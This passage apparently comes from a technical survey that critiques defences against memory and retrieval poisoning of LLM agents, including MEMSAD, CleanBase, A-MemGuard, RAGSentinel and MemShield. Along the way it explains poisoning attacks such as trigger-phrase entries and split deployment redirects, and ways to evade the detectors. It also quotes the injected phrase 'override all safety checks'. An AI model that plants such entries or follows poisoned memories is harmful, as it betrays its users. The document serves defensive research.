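*MEMSAD* (Gowda, May 2026), a write-time detector for agent memory, replaces that list with the queries users have already asked. It compares embeddings, so an entry can score high without copying any query word for word.

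The system keeps a rolling history H of recent queries. When the agent proposes a new entry c, the detector computes the cosine similarity between c and every query q in the history. The basic score is the largest of these:

s_max(c) = max over q in H of cos(c, q)

The version used in the main tests averages the maximum with the mean:

s(c) = ½ s_max(c) + ½ s_mean(c)

An entry aimed at one query should have a high maximum. An entry written to match many queries may not have an unusually high maximum, but its mean should be higher than usual.

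To set the threshold, the developer scores a calibration set of clean entries against the same history and takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores. The detector rejects the new entry if

s(c) > μ + κσ

where κ controls how strict it is. Gowda used κ = 2 and 50 clean entries in the main tests.

Suppose the clean entries have a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08. With κ = 2, the threshold is 0.30 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.46. An entry with a maximum similarity of 0.78 and a mean similarity of 0.20 scores (0.78 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.49, so the detector rejects it. With a maximum of 0.45 and the same mean, the entry would score 0.325 and pass.

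The two maximum values come from Gowda's tests of AgentPoison, which depends on a trigger phrase. The poisoned entry had a similarity of about 0.78 to queries containing the trigger and about 0.45 to the same queries without it. So whether MEMSAD catches this attack depends largely on whether the history includes queries with the trigger.

### The gradient coupling theorem

Gowda's main theoretical claim is that an attacker cannot lower an entry's detection score by slightly changing its embedding without also making the entry harder to retrieve.

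Let e be the embedding of the entry and q* the embedding of the most similar query in the history, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity is R(e) = e · q*. The gradient of R gives the direction in which a small movement of e raises this similarity fastest. For vectors of length 1 it is

∇R = q* − (e · q*) e

Now take any detection score D that is a smooth, strictly increasing function g of R. By the chain rule,

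∇D = g′(R) ∇R

Since g′(R) is positive, the gradients of D and R point in the same direction, so any small movement that lowers the detection score D also lowers R, the entry's similarity to the query. In the simplest case, which is MEMSAD's maximum score, D equals R. With a query at (0.6, 0.8), moving an entry from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0) reduces both from 0.96 to 0.60.

Gowda also argues the converse, that if a detection score does not always rise with R, the attacker can follow some continuous path to a higher similarity and a lower detection score.

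The converse case is a problem for MEMSAD's own combined score, because the score depends on the mean as well as the maximum. In the illustration above, suppose the attacker keeps the maximum at 0.78 but moves the entry away from the other queries, so the mean falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The score then drops to 0.45, just below the threshold, even though the entry is as similar to its target query as before.

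Gowda acknowledges that the coupling is weaker for the combined score, but argues that under an extra assumption, any small change that lowers the combined score must also lower the maximum score. The proof shows only that the two scores' gradients have a positive dot product, which doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the gradients were (1, 0) and (1, 1), a small step in the direction (0.5, −1) would raise the first score and lower the second. The exact guarantee therefore covers the maximum score, not the combined score used in the main experiments.

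Even for the maximum score, the theorem concerns similarity, not rank. An entry whose similarity falls from 0.78 to 0.60 still ranks first if the best clean entry has a similarity of 0.50. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can move the embedding smoothly, but real text changes one word at a time. Gowda shows that replacing words with synonyms can evade the detector with almost no loss of retrieval.

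### The certified detection condition

A second result is meant to say when detection is certain. For a victim's query q*, let s_adv be the poisoned entry's similarity to it, and let s_clean be the highest similarity that any clean reference entry has to the same query. MEMSAD is supposed to detect the entry with certainty if

s_adv − s_clean > κσ + η

where η allows for error in estimating the threshold from a limited number of clean entries. For 50 entries, Gowda puts this error at no more than 0.044. With the illustrative κσ of 0.16 and η rounded to 0.04, the required gap is 0.20. If the closest clean entry has a similarity of 0.45 to the query, the condition covers poisoned entries above 0.65.

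The proof assumes that the victim's query is already in the recorded history. This assumption is reasonable for someone who asks the same few things every week, but it fails for the first request on a new subject and for any query that has dropped out of the rolling history. A longer history would retain more queries, but Gowda's analysis shows that it can be too long, because old queries give a misleading threshold as the user's interests change. The best length grows with (σ/v)^(2/3), where v is the rate of change per step. With σ = 0.08 and v = 0.0001, this is about 86, leaving aside a constant factor.

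The proof for the combined score also assumes that the victim's query is not unusual compared with the rest of the history. Gowda notes that a user working with the attacker could break this assumption by asking planted questions.

The proof also assumes that s_clean is at least about as high as the detection threshold, on the grounds that s_clean is a maximum over the clean entries. This can fail because s_clean is the maximum for one query, whereas the threshold comes from each clean entry's similarity to the whole history. Suppose the store has nothing on the subject of the victim's query, so s_clean is 0.10, and the poisoned entry's similarity to the query is 0.40. The gap of 0.30 satisfies the condition. If 0.40 is also the poisoned entry's maximum similarity over the history, it is below the threshold of 0.46, so the detector accepts the entry. The entry would then rank first for that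 query, since no clean entry scores above 0.10.

Gowda's figures also suggest that the condition does not guarantee detection in practice. In the synonym test, MINJA entries met the condition, with a gap of 0.13 against a required 0.08, but 80% of them went undetected.

### Useful entries also resemble queries

Memories exist to answer later requests, so useful entries should also resemble those requests. If a user keeps asking when a report is due and the agent then saves the date, the note will be close to several past queries, which MEMSAD treats as a sign of poisoning.

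The detector can still work if poisoned entries are closer to the queries than useful entries are. This is plausible when an attacker has optimized the text for retrieval, but less so when an agent stores past requests with their solutions, the kind of memory MINJA attacks. If the system embeds only the request, a legitimate record is a copy of something the user has asked, so its maximum similarity to a history containing that request is 1. Calibrating on such records would raise the threshold and prevent the false alarms, but a poisoned record that looks like a normal request would then pass.

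Gowda's measurements of false alarms conflict. In 20 trials with 1,000 clean entries each, MEMSAD raised none, and the upper confidence limit was 0.4%. In a separate test of how the choice of calibration queries affects the threshold, the rates were much higher:

| Queries used for calibration | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Same subject area as the real ones | 9.0% to 13.8% |
| Half from the same area | 37.0% |
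| Random | 95.4% |
| From another area | 97.4% |

When the calibration queries have little to do with the store's contents, clean entries get low scores and the threshold is set too low, so almost every clean entry exceeds it once real queries arrive. Gowda attributes this to a badly placed threshold rather than a flaw in the score, since AUROC for MINJA and InjecMEM was the same with all four kinds of query. The threshold still matters because it determines what the agent remembers. A new user has no query history, so the developer would have to calibrate on other people's queries.

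Even the 9% rate is hard to accept in a detector that rejects entries outright. An agent that saved 50 clean notes a day would lose four or five of them.

The clean entries in the main tests were synthetic reminders, calendar events, preferences and similar notes. A harder test would use clean entries that directly answer questions in the history.

### Results on the standard attacks

Gowda compared MEMSAD with three other write-time checks on a store of 1,000 clean entries, using reproductions of the AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM attacks. The composite in the last row combines several of these checks.

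| Defence | AgentPoison detected | MINJA detected | InjecMEM detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Text patterns | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Fixed probe questions | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Watermark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Composite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

MEMSAD's detection rate for AgentPoison rose from 0.00 to 1.00, still without false alarms, when Gowda added queries containing the trigger to the calibration. A defender could rarely do this, because the attacker chooses the trigger and has no reason to use it before the poisoned entry is in the store. Once someone uses the trigger, the query enters the history, but a detector that runs only when entries are saved will not recheck the old entry. The 1.00 is therefore best read as the detection rate for a defender who already knows the trigger.

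With ordinary queries, the AUROC values were 0.870 for AgentPoison, 0.914 for MINJA and 0.816 for InjecMEM, much better than the detection rates. Most poisoned entries scored higher than most clean ones, but not high enough to pass μ + 2σ. From the AUROC values, Gowda estimates that the average MINJA entry scored 1.93 standard deviations above the clean mean, and the average InjecMEM entry 1.27. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold at two standard deviations would catch about 47% of MINJA entries and 23% of InjecMEM entries, close to the observed 40% and 20%.

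Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned entries but also flags more clean ones. On a smaller store of 200 entries, reducing κ from 2 to 1 raised detection of InjecMEM from 40% to 80% and the false alarm rate from zero to 10%. More calibration data would not remove this trade-off. Gowda proves that MEMSAD needs close to the minimum number of clean entries to estimate its threshold, but poisoned and clean scores overlap however well the threshold is estimated. Under the same normal model, even the ideal threshold would have an average error rate, across poisoned and clean entries, of about 17% for MINJA and 26% for InjecMEM.

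These detection rates come from very few poisoned entries. The main test used five for AgentPoison, ten for MINJA and fifteen for InjecMEM. Elsewhere in the paper, MEMSAD detects 80% or 100% of MINJA entries with the same encoder and κ. Gowda attributes such differences to the size of the poisoned set and how the detector was calibrated.

The reproduced attacks were also weak. The system retrieved a MINJA entry for only 14% of target queries and an InjecMEM entry for 7%, and neither attack changed GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. Dong and colleagues had reported far higher success for MINJA.

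The entries that MEMSAD misses have low similarity to past queries, so they should be retrieved less often, but a simulation of 20 agents sharing one memory store gives little evidence that this makes them less dangerous. Gowda planted five MINJA-style entries, and agents that retrieved poison could save further copies of it. With κ = 2, the poison reached 90% of the agents by step 14, the same as with no defence, although the number of new poisoned entries fell from 23 to 18. With κ = 1, it did not spread, but this setting gave 10% false alarms on the smaller store.

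MEMSAD takes about a millisecond per entry, while a GPT-4o-mini judge that Gowda tested on the same attacks takes 1.2 seconds. But the judge made no mistakes on 20 poisoned and 50 clean entries per attack. Gowda attributes this to obvious commands in the poisoned texts, such as "override all safety checks", and expects MEMSAD to do better than a judge against attackers who word their entries innocently, though the paper does not test this.

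The results do support comparing entries with queries instead of looking for entries that are unusual within the store. Gowda tried two standard outlier measures based on distance from clean entries. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.42 for AgentPoison and 0.45 for InjecMEM, and it flagged 96% of clean entries at its usual threshold. Distance to the ten nearest clean entries had an AUROC of 0.53 for both attacks. Clean memories cover so many subjects that a poisoned one does not stand out among them. TriShieldRAG's outlier term, which measures distance from the average of the store, might therefore have added little even if it had been working.

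A third alternative, the energy score, does use the query history. It combines an entry's similarities to all the queries, giving the closest ones more weight. Its AUROC was higher than MEMSAD's for MINJA (0.969 against 0.914) but lower for the other two attacks, so using the query history may matter more than MEMSAD's particular formula.

### The composite detector

The paper's most striking result is the composite's perfect detection with no false alarms, but Gowda describes the composite in two incompatible ways.

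Gowda's main text describes the composite as a weighted vote that flags an entry if the total is greater than 0.50. The watermark check has a weight of 0.50, the fixed probe questions 0.30 and the text patterns 0.20. MEMSAD is not part of the vote. If each check adds either its full weight or nothing, the watermark check alone gives exactly 0.50, so at least one other check must also catch the entry. For MINJA, the other two checks caught 40% and 7% of entries, which means that at most 47% were caught by at least one of them. Yes-or-no votes therefore cannot have produced the reported 100%. Graded votes could have, if the other checks added even a small amount to every entry's total, but Gowda doesn't define any grading.

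According to an appendix, the reported results did not use the weighted vote. The composite instead rejected an entry if the watermark check, MEMSAD or the probe questions flagged it. This rule can catch every poisoned entry, but it must flag at least as many clean entries as each check does alone. The probe questions alone flagged 1% of clean entries, yet the composite's reported false-alarm rate is zero. The appendix gives a combined rate of up to 4%.

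Based on the table, MEMSAD and the probe questions would catch at most 47% of MINJA entries (0.40 + 0.07) and at most 80% of InjecMEM entries (0.20 + 0.60) without the watermark. These limits assume that the two checks never catch the same entry. Only AgentPoison detection would stay at 100%, because of the probe questions. The probe questions are 16 prepared queries, and the check flags an entry if its mean similarity to them exceeds 0.19. Gowda chose that threshold partly because it detected the kind of passage that AgentPoison uses, so the 100% is not a result on an unseen attack.

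Unlike the other checks, which look for signs of poisoning, the watermark check tests whether an entry went through the approved writing process. When the system writes a legitimate entry, it slightly favours characters or words from a secret list. The check later counts these and rejects an entry that has too few. The content of an entry that passes may still be false.

That distinction matters most for MINJA, in which the agent itself saves the poisoned record. If the system watermarks whatever the agent saves, the poisoned record gets the mark too. Gowda acknowledges that the check fails silently when automatic saving bypasses it, and the appendix accordingly attributes the composite's perfect result on MINJA to MEMSAD. But in the table, the watermark scores 100% and MEMSAD scores 40%.

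## Comparing entries with each other

The methods described so far score each entry separately, by its text, its source or its similarity to users' questions. An attacker can get around them by making each entry look harmless on its own.

Suppose an attacker wants a programming agent to deploy software to the attacker's server. A note saying that the production system has moved to that server's address might work, but a check against existing memories could find the conflict. The attacker can instead mention in one conversation that the team has two deployment environments, in another that the newer one is faster, and in a third that the newer one is at the attacker's address. None of these notes needs to contradict an existing memory. When the user later asks the agent to deploy to the faster environment, the agent retrieves all three notes and combines them.

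### Direct, distributed and dormant attacks

The example comes from *MemPoison*, a July 2026 benchmark that divides memory poisoning into three levels. At level 1 (L1), the attacker plants one entry that is openly harmful when the agent saves it, such as the note about the production system. At L2, the attacker spreads the attack over several entries that each look plausible. At L3, the attacker plants one entry that has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as a rule to copy an outside address on the month-end financial report.

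The researchers generated 12,760 cases from 100 scenarios and kept 1,227 after filtering and human review. The poison arrives in a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another agent. The test agents use three kinds of memory store: one keeps the text intact, one splits it into facts, and one summarises it into layered notes. Each case runs once with the poison and once without, followed by the same request. The corruption rate is the share of poisoned runs in which the response matches the attacker's goal, so it measures changed behaviour from end to end. These are the averages over ten models:

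| Defence | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| LLM judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combined defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The researchers conclude that write-time checks suppress direct attacks but do not reliably suppress the other two kinds. The consistency check's results support this, since it removed 89% of L1 corruption but only 56% at L2 and 64% at L3. The LLM judge's results support it less well, since it removed 73% at L1 and 75% at L3. More L3 attacks got past the judge mainly because more of them worked without it. The evidence that write-time checks are less effective is therefore strongest for attacks spread over several entries.

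The published examples are also more suspicious than the definitions suggest. One of the three deployment notes contains the attacker's address, and the dormant rule is an explicit instruction to send documents to an outsider. Checking who supplied the address might stop both attacks.

An attack spread across several entries is harder to carry out because the agent has to retrieve all the pieces. In an audit of write-time defences, 38.6% of L2 cases got into the store but failed because the agent didn't retrieve the full set. When it did, the attack worked 83.6% of the time. Ranking entries by source reliability helped a lot at L2 but little elsewhere, probably because pushing one piece out of the results is enough to stop a split attack.

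To test whether the pieces really depend on each other, the researchers removed entries from the retrieved batch and ran the request again. Let Δᵢ be the change in the response after removing entry i, and Δᵢⱼ the change after removing i and j together. The interaction between them is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Suppose an attack needs both entries, and the change is 1 when the response returns to normal and 0 when it stays the same. Removing either entry or both defeats the attack, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries are copies of each other, either one works alone, so only removing both defeats the attack and Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The average for L2 was positive but modest, at 0.18. Ω is a tool for studying known attacks, since the researchers already knew which entries to remove.

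### Why planted documents resemble each other

Attacks on retrieval stores more often plant near-copies of the same entry than entries that complement each other. PoisonedRAG, for instance, plants five documents per question, which can outnumber the correct ones.

Poisoned documents that target the same question resemble each other for three reasons. They must all be close to that question to be retrieved, and they all support the same false answer. In the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, where the attacker has no access to the retriever, each one also begins with a copy of the question.

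Two documents can both be close to the question and still differ considerably from each other. If each has cosine similarity c to the question (c ≥ 0), their similarity to each other is at least 2c² − 1, which is 0.62 when c is 0.9 but only 0.22 when c is 0.78. Any similarity above this minimum has to come from shared wording and content, which an attacker can vary.

### CleanBase: finding groups in the whole store

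Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, published in May, search the whole store for such groups before anyone uses it. The method has three steps:

1. CleanBase links two documents if either is among the other's ten most similar, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
2. It samples half of these links, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and deletes every link that does not exceed τ = μ + zσ. The default for z is 2.5.
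3. It looks for cliques, groups of at least three documents in which every document has a link to every other, and flags all their members.

If the links have a mean similarity of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.60 + 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.80. Five planted documents with similarities around 0.9 keep all ten links between them, so CleanBase flags all five. Three genuine articles, A, B and C, might have similarities of 0.83 between A and B, 0.82 between B and C, and 0.74 between A and C. The link between A and C is below the threshold, so it is removed and the three no longer form a clique.

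Without the second step, the method flagged 99.5% of clean documents on the Natural Questions dataset, because nearly every document belongs to a group of loosely related neighbours.

CleanBase cannot detect a single planted document. The document's nearest neighbours are genuine documents on the same subject, and it is unlikely to be much closer to them than they are to each other. Two planted documents share only one link, which is not a clique. CleanBase would miss the false address notice from the earlier sections for this reason, and an attacker who knows the method can plant fewer or less similar documents to avoid detection.

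The pieces of an L2 attack would probably pass too. They contain different statements about the same subject, so they may be no closer to each other than ordinary notes about one project.

### How CleanBase performed

Jin and colleagues tested nine attacks on six datasets. The table gives average detection rates for five of them, alongside the rates for two existing detectors that check each document separately for injected instructions. The naive attack tells the model to give a certain answer to a certain question. GASLITEing and Phantom optimize documents so that the system retrieves them for several questions or for a trigger.

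| | CleanBase | PromptGuard | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive attack | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |
| GASLITEing | 100% | 96.2% | 48.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 94.3% | 64.4% | 1.6% |
| Phantom | 83.5% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 65.8% | 55.2% | 2.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.9% | 27.9% | 0.4% |

The white-box version of PoisonedRAG uses access to the retriever to tune each document separately towards the question. Jin and colleagues attribute CleanBase's weaker result against this version to the tuning, which does nothing to keep the documents similar to each other. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 72.6% of these documents, and the share of target questions that got the attacker's answer fell only from 91% to 73%. Averaged over all six datasets, attack success fell from 58% to 30% for the white-box version and from 53% to 8% for the black-box version.

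On Natural Questions, CleanBase flagged roughly 48,000 (1.8%) of the 2.68 million clean documents. If the attacker planted 500 documents, five for each of 100 questions, CleanBase caught about 450 of them, which means fewer than 1% of its flags were correct.

Removing all those documents barely affected the answers. Average answer quality on questions the attacker had not targeted was 75.1% with CleanBase and 74.7% with no defence. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets containing the same knowledge many times over. That is plausible for a collection drawn from Wikipedia, but it may not hold for an agent's memory. An agent that saves a similar note after every weekly meeting would create a clique of genuine entries, and CleanBase would flag the whole group, leaving no copy. Comparing who wrote the entries and when might separate such notes from an attack.

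The results also depend heavily on the embedding model. CleanBase missed 9.6% of black-box PoisonedRAG documents on Natural Questions with its default model, but 41.6% and 92.6% with two other common models. The published error rates therefore may not carry over to a developer's own choice of model.

Jin and colleagues derive upper limits for both error rates, but these add little assurance. The limit on missed documents assumes at least three planted documents per target. The limit on false alarms includes the term

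e^λ (k − 1) λ

where k is the number of neighbours and λ is the number of planted documents multiplied by the chance that two unrelated documents exceed the threshold. Jin and colleagues suggest that this chance is below 0.01 when z = 2.5 and similarities follow a normal curve. The exact figure for a normal curve is 0.0062. With 500 planted documents, λ is 3.1 and the term comes to about 620, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The true chance is probably far smaller, because the threshold comes from pairs that were already close neighbours, but the limit is only useful if someone measures it.

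### RAGDefender: the same idea in a retrieved batch

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, a filter that looks for similar passages among those retrieved for one question. It first estimates how many passages are poisoned and then identifies which ones.

For questions that a single passage can answer, the filter splits the batch into two clusters. It then finds the five most important words in the batch and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. If more than half of the passages do, it uses the size of the larger cluster as its estimate. Otherwise, it uses the size of the smaller one. For questions that need several passages, it counts those whose mean and median similarity to the rest are both above the batch's typical values.

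Given an estimate that N passages are poisoned, the filter selects the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if N is 1. It scores each passage by adding up the squared similarities of the selected pairs that include it, subtracting the square when a similarity is negative. It then removes the N passages with the highest scores.

Suppose three of five passages are poisoned, each pair of poisoned passages has a similarity of 0.9, and the estimated number of poisoned passages is correctly three. The three selected pairs contain only poisoned passages, and each poisoned passage is in two of them, so it scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. The two clean passages score 0, and the filter keeps them.

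If only one passage is poisoned and the estimate is one, the filter removes one passage from the closest pair, even though both passages in that pair could be clean.

The filter can work well even when most passages are poisoned. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, with four times as many poisoned passages as clean ones, it cut attack success against the Gemini model from 89% to 2%. Results were weaker in a retrieval system called BlendedRAG, where poisoned passages outnumbered clean ones six to one and attack success on the MS MARCO dataset fell only from 87% to 78%. The filter takes under a second on an ordinary processor and needs no extra calls to a language model.

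RAGDefender may do more harm when there is no attack. The first version of its estimate of how many passages are poisoned is never zero, because each of the two clusters always contains at least one passage. If five clean passages on a well-covered subject share the same important words, the filter treats the larger cluster as poisoned and removes three or four of them. The Natural Questions tests would rarely have shown this, because each clean set had one passage with the answer and four irrelevant ones. RAGDefender also has no guarantee about how many poisoned passages it can handle.

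### A-MemGuard: comparing conclusions

CleanBase and RAGDefender treat close agreement between entries as suspicious. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a retrieval-time defence for agent memory that treats disagreement as suspicious. It compares what the entries lead the agent to do rather than their wording.

When a request arrives, the agent retrieves several memories. For each one, the language model explains how that memory bears on the request, and the system reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations:

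ρᵢ = (e₁ → e₂ → … → e_L)

A divergence score then measures how far each chain is from the others. The framework allows different formulas for this score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the memory from the agent.

Suppose a user asks which email to answer first, and one of the messages is an urgent-sounding phishing attempt. Three memories lead the agent to check the sender and start with a known client. A fourth, planted by the attacker, advises prioritizing urgent-looking emails, which seems reasonable on its own. For this request, its chain leads to the phishing message while the other three lead elsewhere, so the system flags the fourth memory.

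The flagged chain goes into a separate store of lessons. Before the agent acts, the system turns the agent's plan into the same kind of chain and looks for similar lessons. If it finds any, the model must reconsider the plan using those lessons. This is meant to stop an attack in which the agent saves its own mistake and later copies it.

The ICML 2026 conference listing for *A-MemGuard* includes the claim that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. The reductions of that size in the detailed results are mostly at the retrieval stage. These are the end-to-end results against AgentPoison, the attack that uses a trigger phrase:

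| Model and retriever | Health records, before → after | General questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 36.0% → 23.3% |
| Llama, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 48.1% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 12.8% | 28.2% → 18.0% |
| Llama, REALM | 100% → 6.4% | 53.8% → 34.4% |

The average success rate of a MINJA-style attack carried out through ordinary questions fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. These reductions are substantial, but about a quarter of attacks still worked.

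The defence works better when it has more memories to compare. In one health-records test, Wei and colleagues found that end-to-end attack success fell from 42% with two retrieved memories to 4% with eight. When only two memories are retrieved and they disagree, there is no majority. Removing the lesson store raised attack success only from 36% to 41% but cut accuracy on normal requests from 64% to 38%. The lessons therefore seem to matter more for usefulness than for security.

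When no attack was under way, the defense lowered accuracy on the health-records task from 83.0% to 71.3% with GPT-4o-mini and DPR, although it raised accuracy on general questions. It also adds model calls to each request, because the system must generate an explanation for every retrieved memory.

A more basic difficulty is that many memory stores contain plain facts. A note that Anna's address has changed does not lead to a line of reasoning that other memories can confirm or contradict. If the agent retrieves it with notes about Anna's job and favourite restaurant, only one memory bears on where to send the email. If the agent also retrieves a note with the old address, the vote is one against one. If several old notes contain the old address, the correct new one is the outlier and could even end up in the lesson store as a mistake.

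Wei and colleagues did not test this case directly. They report that chains from harmful and harmless records shared less than 1% of their relations on average, but the records came from a dataset of agent safety scenarios. The smaller reductions on general questions are consistent with the objection, though other differences between the two tasks could explain them.

### RAGSentinel and the limits of a majority

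*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also looks for entries that depart from the majority, but it compares vectors instead of written explanations. A separate encoder processes the question alone, then with each retrieved document. The difference between the two internal states is the shift caused by that document. After removing noise and limiting unusually large shifts, the method subtracts the average shift, leaving a residual vector zᵢ for each document.

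It then finds the geometric median c, the point with the smallest total distance to all the residuals. A few extreme points can pull an ordinary average a long way, but they move the geometric median much less. The score for document i is

dᵢ = (1 − λ)[1 − cos(zᵢ, c)] + λLᵢ

where Lᵢ is the document's average cosine distance from its nearest neighbours in the batch, and λ shifts weight to whichever part varies more across the batch. The filter passes on at most half of the documents, rounded up, choosing those with the lowest scores.

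In the standard tests, one of ten retrieved documents was poisoned. RAGSentinel cut attack success on Natural Questions with Llama from 38% to 3%, and kept it at or below 11% in every combination of model, dataset and attack. Accuracy without an attack sometimes fell considerably, for example from 86% to 72% for Llama on MS MARCO. RAGSentinel was not always the best defence. With Mistral on MS MARCO, the older method RobustRAG, which processes each document in isolation, had lower attack success (3% against 5%) and higher accuracy (87% against 77%).

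Quan and colleagues also prove that every document the filter passes on is clean if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned, the clean residuals lie close together, and the poisoned residuals lie far enough from the clean ones.

With k = 5, the guarantee therefore allows at most two poisoned documents, and the filter passes on three. One of its conditions limits how far poison can move the geometric median:

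r₀ > [k / (k − 2k′)] Δ

k′ is the number of poisoned documents, Δ is the greatest distance between any two clean residuals, and r₀ is a lower limit on the distance of their centre from zero. r₀ must exceed 5Δ/3 with one poisoned document and 5Δ with two, so the second requires the clean residuals to be three times as close together for the same r₀. If Δ is 0.3 and r₀ is 1, the condition holds for one poisoned document (1 > 0.5) but fails for two (1 < 1.5). The theorem's other conditions must also hold, even with one poisoned document.

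With three poisoned documents, the guarantee fails however clearly the poisoned and clean documents differ. If the three agree with each other, they are the majority, and the filter may keep them and discard the two clean ones.

The proof assumes the separation between clean and poisoned residuals, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false document will produce it. A defender also cannot check for this separation on a given question without knowing which documents are poisoned. The guarantee therefore describes when the method works, but a defender cannot use it to certify a particular answer.

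The standard PoisonedRAG attack violates the majority condition at k = 5. When Jin and colleagues retrieved five documents per question from Natural Questions, the black-box version had planted 98% of them. Running CleanBase first reduced this to 9%, or fewer than one of the five on average, which is within RAGSentinel's limit for a typical question. For the white-box version, 71% of the retrieved documents were still poisoned after CleanBase, or about 3.5 of the five, so a majority filter would usually favor the poisoned documents.

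## Writer, time and context records in a retrieved batch

Five retrieved entries that agree may come from five people or from one attacker, and the text often does not show which. The store's provenance records might show this if they include each entry's writer, time and session.

*Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) proves that write-time detectors that use only embeddings cannot reliably tell planted batches from ordinary ones when the two have nearly the same distribution of embeddings. This limit does not apply to detectors that use provenance, though they may still fail for other reasons.

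*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) uses these records to score each retrieved batch before the agent acts on it. The researchers work at Samsung Semiconductor's research centre in Bengaluru and presented the defence at an ICML 2026 workshop. The workshop is non-archival and limits papers to eight pages, according to its call for papers (FAGEN, *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, 2026), so the results are best treated as preliminary.

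### Three measures of coordination

MemShield is designed for an attacker who can add entries, directly or by asking the agent questions, but cannot delete entries or alter the encoder. At least two of the k retrieved entries are poisoned. The poisoned entries share writers, enter the store close together in time, and have the same context tag, such as a session identifier. MemShield measures each of these properties on a scale from 0 to 1:

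- Time burst: T = (pairs of entries written within a time Δ of each other) / (all pairs)
- Writer overlap: W = 1 − (number of different writers) / k
- Context overlap: C = (entries with the most common tag) / k

Deshmukh and colleagues illustrate the score with the question "Could a vegan eat a Reuben sandwich?" The correct answer is no, because the sandwich contains meat, but the attacker wants the agent to answer yes. Three of the four entries the agent retrieves are planted paraphrases of the false answer, which one account wrote in one session at two-second intervals. The fourth is a genuine definition from a wiki, with a different date and context.

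Four entries make six pairs, and the planted entries account for three close pairs, so T = 3/6 = 0.50. Two writers wrote the four entries, so W = 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. Three entries share a tag, so C = 3/4 = 0.75.

A logistic function turns a weighted sum of the features, z, into a score s between 0 and 1:

z = β₁T + β₂W + β₃C + b

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The β values are learned weights, b is a constant, and the features may be rescaled first. The score is 0.5 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. The threshold is 0.78 (z ≈ 1.3), the value that 95% of clean batches stay below. The sandwich batch scores 0.91 (z ≈ 2.3), so MemShield flags it.

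Context overlap has the largest weight and writer overlap the smallest. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge model, the weights are 1.5 for context, 1.2 for time and 0.8 for writers. The order is the same for the other three models, though the weights differ slightly. This part of the defence never calls a model, so those differences probably come from the batches used for fitting.

### The judge and its threshold

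If the metadata score is below its threshold, an LLM judge checks the batch one entry at a time. It receives each entry with its writer, time and context tag, and answers YES for malicious or NO for benign. MemShield takes the probability that the model assigns to YES for each entry and uses the highest of the k probabilities as the batch's score, M. It flags the batch if M exceeds a second threshold and accepts it otherwise.

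This judge, like the retrieval-time judge that Bhowmik tested, does not receive the user's question. It also rates each entry separately, so it cannot compare them.

Deshmukh and colleagues set the judge's threshold by split-conformal calibration. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the general method. The developer computes the score for N clean examples and uses a high quantile of those scores as the threshold. The method requires no assumption about the judge's quality, but the clean examples and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely.

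MemShield uses N = 30 clean batches and a target error rate of α = 0.05. The ordinary 95% quantile is the 29th smallest of the 30 scores, since 0.95 × 30 = 28.5, rounded up. A new clean batch is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/31, or about 0.065. The same reasoning for any N and α gives

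P(false alarm) ≤ (1 + αN) / (N + 1) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

With MemShield's values, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 0.082, which is the bound that Deshmukh and colleagues state.

Angelopoulos and Bates avoid the extra 1/31 by setting the threshold at the score with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is the highest of the 30. A new clean batch exceeds that score with a probability of at most 1/31, or 0.032, so the bound is α. This threshold is higher, so the judge is less likely to catch an attack.

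Either bound is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that this may not satisfy someone with only one set, which could be an unlucky one. Under their formula, a threshold at the 29th of 30 scores has about an 18% chance of giving an actual false alarm rate above 10%. A larger set reduces the risk. A variance formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the false alarm rate a standard deviation, around a 5% target, of about 3.9 percentage points with 30 examples, 1.5 with 200 and 0.7 with 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes, and Deshmukh and colleagues advise recalibrating MemShield with at least 200.

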